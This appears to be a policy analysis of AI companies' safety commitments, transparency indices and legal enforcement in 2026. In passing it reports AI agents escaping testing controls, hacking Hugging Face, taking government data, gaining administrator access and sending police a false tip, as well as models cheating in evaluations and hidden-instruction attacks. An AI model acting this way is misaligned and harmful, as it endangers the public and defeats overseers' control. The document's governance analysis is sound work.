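Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) treats the 17-point fall in the average score as evidence that the industry was becoming more secretive. The fall alone can't show this, because in 2025 Stanford changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies that all scored below the average. The decline in companies' cooperation is better evidence. Of the companies Stanford contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Improvement was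 still possible under the new indicators, since IBM and the AI company Writer raised their scores considerably.

Anthropic didn't submit a report for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so Stanford's researchers compiled one from public information, as they did for xAI. The two companies' scores may therefore partly reflect what the researchers could find, although an AI agent helped look for anything they had missed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Another author independently reviewed his contributions.

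### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge the companies' safety practices. The July 2026 edition of its assessment covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven reviewers graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, counting an A as 4, a B as 3 and so on, and then averaged the areas to get an overall score.

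The table compares this edition with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The last column shows how the Stanford scores changed.

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 to July 2026 | Information-sharing grade | Stanford score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 to 2.66 | A− to B+ | Down less than 10 points |
| OpenAI | 2.31 to 2.28 | B to B− | Down 14 points |
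| Google DeepMind | 2.08 to 2.01 | C to B− | Down less than 10 points |
| Meta | 1.10 to 1.32 | D− to D+ | Down 29 points |
| xAI | 1.17 to 0.65 | C to D | First scored in 2025 |

xAI's decline is the largest. The company had answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but didn't for this one, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth, partly through a more detailed safety framework. The top three companies barely changed overall. OpenAI's grade did fall from C+ to C, but only because a drop of 0.03 points took it across a grade boundary.

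The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the scores don't cover the Hugging Face attack, the White House Accord, the embedded evaluators or any change in how open companies were in the autumn.

Some of the indicators are also odd measures of disclosure. One of the ten for information sharing records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be open about its models and still oppose that ban. The reviewers decide how much these indicators count, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how the indicators affected the grades.

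The institute acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. Its scores may be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for one that writes persuasively about weak safeguards. The latest survey includes questions about financial and governance ties between companies and their evaluators. This should help readers judge how independent the tests are, though the companies supply these answers too.

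Testing the models directly avoids some of this dependence. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker of outside tests after the November releases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material the AI reads. These tests can't show how a company governs itself, but their results can contradict reassuring claims in its card.

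### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

One way to judge incident reports is to count the days between a company discovering an incident and telling the public. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026 and disclosed the link the next day.

That is very quick, but the measure makes OpenAI look better than it should. The attack began on 11 July, ten days before OpenAI disclosed it. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover incidents later, but can still score well if it discloses them immediately after discovery.

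The earliest of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July occurred in tests in April, at least 91 days earlier. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches much later, so it did not necessarily keep quiet about them for that long. An incident report should ideally give the dates on which the incident began, the company noticed it and the company told those affected, so that readers can distinguish poor monitoring from slow disclosure.

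Disclosures published quickly can also lack detail. OpenAI made its first announcement within a day but didn't publish its technical report until August. Publishing a short notice immediately makes sense as long as the company publishes a full account later.

Late discovery also affects other documents. Anthropic released Fable 5 and published its card in June, before any of the breaches were public. In the later card for Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty created by the recent incident disclosures.

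## How earlier voluntary commitments were kept

AI companies have made formal promises about outside testing and disclosure since 2023, which provide a record to compare with the pledges of September 2026. The companies kept some of these promises and failed to keep others, and in many cases nobody outside them can tell whether a promise was kept.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have both their own staff and "independent domain experts" attack major new models to find faults. They also promised to publish what their models could and couldn't do, along with the results of safety tests. Other commitments included protecting model weights and rewarding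 outsiders who reported flaws. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until laws covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company used external red teams. A company earned a point for each action that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had taken. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

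A company's overall score is its share of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Every question counts equally, so the seven questions on public reporting affect the total much more than the two on rewards for reporting flaws.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
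|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
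| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

(The paper also gives the average for model weights as 17%, because it scores Palantir in two different ways.)

Only eight of the 16 companies had public evidence of external red-teaming, and Microsoft, which ranked fourth overall, wasn't one of them. All 16 described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise capabilities, so the number that published safety evaluations is the better measure of whether the promise had an effect.

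The scores can be too low because public reporting was the only commitment that required a company to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well may have good reasons not to explain how. Other scoring choices can make the scores too high. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because their models produced neither, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

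The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's usual business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, a high score reflects the kind of company that signed first more than the effect of signing.

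Companies' claims of compliance weren't always reliable. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

### Access for government testers

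At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute this access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough in view of this, the department answered that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

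The institute later got access and has since tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 5, but the promise to a specific government produced little in its first six months.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that allowed the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to test their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies a point for sharing non-public safety information with the government. OpenAI continued to cooperate after the institute was first renamed, and the fact that CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is good evidence that it had real access. The public can't calculate how often the companies complied, because nobody has published which models the institute asked to test and which it received.

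### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others later brought the total to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would respond if a risk reached one. If it couldn't keep a risk below the threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

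By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The eight that hadn't included all three Chinese signatories. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The promise therefore led at most nine of the other 17 companies to publish one.

A company could also keep this promise by publishing a framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the wording was often too vague to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

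Checking whether a company follows its safety framework usually requires inside information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such checks from outsiders.

Anthropic had already checked itself once. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in its first year:

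- it had finished its latest tests three days late;
- it had changed some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy;
- some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities;
- in one area, it hadn't designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It could report being three days late only because the policy had set a three-month interval for testing models, instead of promising to test them "regularly".

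### Anthropic's promise to pause

The RSP, first published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. It made conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers naturally took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

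Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
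2. Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

According to the policy itself, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

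Anthropic's earlier promise on safeguards was always weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but the second made the exception much broader.

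Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

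This is hard to reconcile with the commitments that Anthropic and the other companies signed in Seoul, where the promise not to proceed made no exception for cases in which rivals were careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that wants to continue can decide that the risk is still tolerable.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend partly on competitors. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's RSP, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

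### What Anthropic promised instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the promise to pause mainly with promises to disclose. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and report cases where its safeguards differed from what it had previously described. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

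Anthropic published its first risk report with the new policy in February and its second by 15 August, within the six months allowed. In the second report, Anthropic admitted that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin 2026). The new rules therefore brought a failure to light, but anyone who relied on the February report had too favourable a picture until Anthropic itself corrected it.

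Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if two conditions hold. Anthropic must have concluded that a model could dramatically accelerate important research, for example by doubling the pace of AI progress, and the public version of the report must omit information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers then receive a nearly complete version and assess the argument and the redactions. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require outside review, but METR reviewed part of that month's report anyway.

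Anthropic therefore has considerable control over when the duty begins. Ajeya Cotra of METR believed by November that the company had crossed its acceleration threshold, but her opinion doesn't trigger a review. A change in April 2026 reduced this control somewhat by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, request reviews and approve the reviewers.

The policy also introduced a roadmap of public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. The goal was demanding, with a deadline and a clear comparison, so a non-binding promise can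 still lead to real work, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

### Whether changing a promise is breaking it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the first RSP was always meant to be improved. In his view, it didn't need to be unbreakable to be useful, because a company that sets itself a public standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. He says bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

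His best evidence is Anthropic's work on stopping people from tricking its models into helping with biological and chemical weapons. The work required cooperation from many teams that had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very like the RSP. The gap in the filters for contractors weakens this example but doesn't refute it, since the filters exist and apply to the public.

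Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises can make a company less safe. Staff may spend their time meeting the letter of a requirement that no longer matters, and come to resent safety work in general. As Anthropic prepared for the stricter levels of its old policy, he could see no plausible way to meet them in time without pausing, possibly for years. He felt that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments, since a company that must stop when it declares a model dangerous has a strong reason not to do so.

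That last argument is good, but it could equally support letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 mostly makes it less burdensome to declare that it has, and leaves the decision with Anthropic.

Critics object that people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it had influenced important decisions. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They still came to view the update more favourably than at first, particularly because they thought the roadmap and risk reports helped make up for the lost promise. They had already doubted that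 Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions gives the critics some further support. Several came when a requirement had just caused difficulty or might soon have applied:

| Date | Situation | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic had missed its three-month testing interval by three days | Interval extended to six months |
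| May 2025 | Anthropic was about to bring in, or had just brought in, a stricter security standard | Standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models could do a junior researcher's job, which would have required a detailed safety argument | Threshold removed, along with the promise of that argument |
| May 2026 | The next month, Anthropic judged less confidently than before that a new model couldn't help make novel biological weapons | Definition of that threshold revised |

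Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. A company that keeps revising its requirements as they begin to matter gives outsiders little reason to rely on the ones that remain. The revisions may be innocent, since people discover a rule's flaws when they try to apply it. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, and the May 2026 definition may be more accurate than the old one. Anthropic also publishes its changes, which is how outsiders can compile such a table.

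Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei cited the delay of Claude Mythos as one of several costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed version 3.0 among his criticisms of the company. A company can therefore abandon a promise before it has to act on it and still act cautiously afterward.

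### Which promises companies kept

Developers seem more likely to keep a promise if it states a precise act, a date and a recipient, and if the public can see proof that they kept it.

| Promise | Precise act? | Date? | Named recipient? | Public proof? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming (White House, 2023) | Partly: no minimum amount | With major releases | No | Not required | Public evidence for 8 of 16 companies by the end of 2024 |
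| Early testing (Bletchley, 2023) | Partly: extent not settled in public | Before release | UK institute | Not required | 1 of 4 companies by late April 2024 |
| Safety frameworks (Seoul, 2024) | Yes: publish a document | February 2025 | No | The document | 12 of 20 companies by November 2025 |
| Model access (US agreements, 2024) | Yes: direct access | No public schedule | US institute | Occasional accounts | Some tests confirmed; overall rate unknown |
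| Pausing (Anthropic, 2023) | Only for the nearer danger levels | No | No | No | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Risk reports (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes: publish a report | Every three to six months | No | The report | Second report on time |

Companies seem most likely to keep a commitment when it specifies a precise act and the public can check whether they did it. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, so failing to publish one is embarrassing. Naming a recipient did not help much after Bletchley, perhaps because the UK institute could not compel companies to comply and depended on their goodwill for future access.

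Six promises are too few to establish that these features led companies to comply, and the features are also related to how hard a promise is to keep. Publishing a report is far easier than pausing development, so companies might have kept promises to publish more often regardless of wording. A company may also choose precise wording because it already intends to comply. Public proof makes compliance easier to count, so companies may have kept some of the promises with poor results more often than the table shows.

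## When a voluntary promise can be enforced

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise that includes outside evaluation. Nobody can take a company to court simply for breaking the Accord, but a company that misleads its customers or investors about safety may break laws that long predate AI.

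### What the Accord promises

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

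The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
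2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The first promise is the hardest to keep, because a single escaped agent would breach it if "ensure" is read literally. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported in October that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Some of this may have happened before the Accord, and the Accord sets no penalty for anything that happened afterwards.

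A company could keep the third promise without having any model tested, because an auditor could confirm only that its monitoring software runs as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document doesn't create a common auditor or set a testing method. The four clauses also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, how much the auditor may see or who pays. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the clauses don't mention publication.

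The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The Accord isn't enforceable because no statute backs it and its clauses give nobody the right to sue. It would also be hard to treat as a contract, since the clauses list what the companies will do and offer them nothing in return. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as calling the commitments voluntary and Trump as calling them "morally" binding. According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

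### What the signatories have done since

Administration officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and set dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

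These dates make the Accord easier to check. But METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so a company that read the Accord's word "hire" literally might need a different auditor, probably a commercial one.

The table shows what the public record established by early December.

| Company | Outside auditor or evaluator | Independent board committee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's team began work by mid-October; Anthropic chose Accenture before the Accord | Not established; a separate trust can request outside reviews |
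| OpenAI | Four assessors announced on 16 November | A Safety and Security Committee existed before the Accord |
| Google | Not established; it announced US government tests of Gemini 4 Carbon in November | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established |
| Nvidia | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established |

A company may have acted even where the finding is "not established." It may have hired an auditor without announcing it, and the first deadline was still weeks away.

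The Accord had little to do with Anthropic's evaluators, which Amodei had already promised. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's assessments satisfy the Accord, partly because it requires so little. OpenAI can keep its promise to the White House while providing less than the employee-like access Altman offered.

### Other laws that can make a promise bind

Suppose a company, Alder, announces in March that outside evaluators will have employee-like access. In June it signs a contract that limits them to selected models and approved staff. Alder's sales brochure keeps advertising employee-like access until a journalist obtains the contract in September.

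Several areas of American law might apply. The table simplifies them.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court or agency can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | An end to the practice; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |
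| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some other public lawyers; people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice; for a statement, that it was likely to deceive the public | An injunction and the return of money; civil penalties in public lawyers' suits |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors who traded the shares | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors normally also need to show that it caused a loss | Damages for investors; penalties and repayment of profits in SEC cases |
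| Contract | The other party to the contract | The company broke a term of the contract | Usually compensation for losses; occasionally an order to perform |
| Corporate charter or state agreement | A state attorney general; sometimes large shareholders | A breach of the agreement, or directors' neglect of the company's stated mission | An order to comply or to change how the company governs itself |

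Alder is most exposed under **consumer protection** law. A vague promise is hard to prove false. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", and courts tend to treat language like this as an aspiration. "Employee-like access" is much more specific, and a court can check it by comparing what the evaluators saw with what an employee sees.

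Alder might argue that it meant to provide the access when it made the announcement. That would help defend the March statement, which was about the future, but not the brochure, which became false in June. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it has often pursued companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't care who evaluates it, but a hospital might have chosen Alder because of the claim. Even if the FTC won, Alder might not pay a fine the first time. The main effect of a first case can be an order that makes the voluntary promise binding. Facebook paid no fine when it settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

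California can immediately seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have some discretion in how they count violations. Alder would owe at most $25,000 if a court counted ten misleading statements, but up to $250 million if it counted 100,000 customers who received the brochure.

**Securities law.** Alder's investors would have a legal claim if the company repeated the statement to them and the part about access was important enough to affect their investment decisions. If Alder's shares didn't fall when the journalist revealed the truth, the investors would have trouble showing a loss. The rules are stricter for the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Investors can generally sue over a serious misstatement in them without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares, so they have a strong reason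 to describe their evaluators accurately in these documents.

The Accord could also matter to investors. Crowell & Moring notes that in 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the SEC make companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. If the SEC did so, a company whose board committee did no actual oversight would have to admit it or risk a lawsuit.

**Contracts.** The evaluators probably couldn't sue Alder, since it gave them everything their contract required. Alder promised more in its public announcement, but the public isn't a party to the contract. Even evaluators with a better contract might not sue, because they would have few financial losses to recover and would want Alder to invite them back.

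A contract can still protect an evaluator that wants to speak. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. With the same right, Alder's evaluators could have corrected the brochure themselves in June.

Customers could do more than evaluators to enforce a promise of access. A bank buying Alder's model might insist on a contract that requires Alder to give outside evaluators employee-like access and lets the bank cancel if it doesn't. Cancellation could cost Alder much more than a small award of damages, and the bank would have less reason than an evaluator to worry about upsetting the company.

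A company's charter or its agreement with a state would help enforce a voluntary promise only if it covered that promise. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission written into its charter, can sue if they hold enough shares and think its directors have neglected that mission. But directors have wide discretion in balancing the mission against profit, so a lawsuit over one disappointing evaluation contract would be weak.

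An agreement with an attorney general can be much more specific. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that the plan was "subject to review" to protect its charitable mission, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cleared the restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

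OpenAI may therefore already have had a legal duty to maintain something like the committee it promised in the Accord. States can't easily obtain the same agreement from Google or Meta, which have no charitable mission to protect and don't need an attorney general's approval for this kind of restructuring.

Altman's pledge would be harder to enforce than Alder's, because it had no date and OpenAI described the narrower terms when it announced its assessors. Failing to keep the pledge would not by itself make it legally deceptive.

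### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The agency didn't say whether it had found any violation, Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

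In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the FTC is asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A source cited by Engadget said the FTC also wants marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

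The marketing materials could be particularly useful, because the FTC needs to compare what a company told its customers with the company's own records. If the materials mention outside evaluation, the FTC could check those claims too. But a demand for documents isn't an accusation, and many investigations end without the FTC accusing the company of anything.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. He is therefore investigating companies whose success he is also supposed to promote. This is a reason not to depend on the FTC alone, though it doesn't show that he will be lenient.

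### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The fullest account, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), describes two claims, neither of them for breach of the 2025 agreement. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means that it harmed a community or a considerable number of people.

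California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return money gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and has called the attack a "warning shot". The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

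According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which readers could mistake for 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The claim about OpenAI's testing assurances is the part of the case closest to enforcing a promise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, although it had assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court accepts that such assurances can deceive the public, the same challenge could apply to claims about outside evaluators.

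OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

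The first part of this reply may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than its rivals', but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true. The reports better answer the state's complaint about a "lack of transparency", but they show what OpenAI did after the attack, and the case is largely about what it did and said beforehand. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the press reported the filing.

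Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued the company and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, and its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office says the law authorises it to bring such cases in the public interest, so it doesn't have to wait for an injured customer to sue.

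### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

If companies can get into legal trouble for breaking voluntary promises, they may make fewer promises or vaguer ones. Suppose Alder expects to gain 20 in goodwill by promising employee-like access but thinks there is a 30% chance that it will fall short. Without enforcement, it makes the promise. If enforcement means it would lose 100 by falling short, the expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain, so it doesn't make the promise. It might instead promise "some access", which brings only 12 in goodwill but carries a 5% risk of falling short, for an expected loss of 5.

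The public would lose an ambitious promise that Alder had a 70% chance of keeping, but the remaining promises would be more reliable. If the chance of falling short were 10%, Alder would still promise employee-like access, because its expected loss of 10 would be less than its gain of 20.

OpenAI's language became more cautious between Altman's pledge in September and the announcement of its assessors in November. During that time, the FTC and California both demanded information from the company. Lawyers may well have advised more careful wording, but OpenAI could also have narrowed the offer because of cost, security or second thoughts. No public evidence shows which reason mattered.

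Enforcement may also discourage disclosure. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and a company that sees its own reports quoted in a lawsuit may search less thoroughly for other incidents. Attorneys general could reduce this risk by seeking lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly.

Companies can also protect themselves by separating goals from statements of fact. Anthropic calls its safety roadmap non-binding, so readers know that the company may miss a target. Alder could have said that it hoped to provide employee-like access and then accurately described the access evaluators had so far. It would have received less praise in March but given no grounds for accusing it of deception in September.

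Making no safety promises wouldn't fully protect a company. California's nuisance claim depends on what OpenAI's agents did and how the company tested them, so it could proceed even if OpenAI had never promised anything about safety. But a nuisance claim usually comes after the harm, and it gives evaluators no right of access. Legislators would have to pass a law to require a company that has promised nothing to give evaluators access before harm occurs.

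## Laws that require evaluation and disclosure

By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws that impose duties on frontier AI developers. Most of these duties concern disclosure. Only the Illinois law requires regular outside audits, which begin in 2028.

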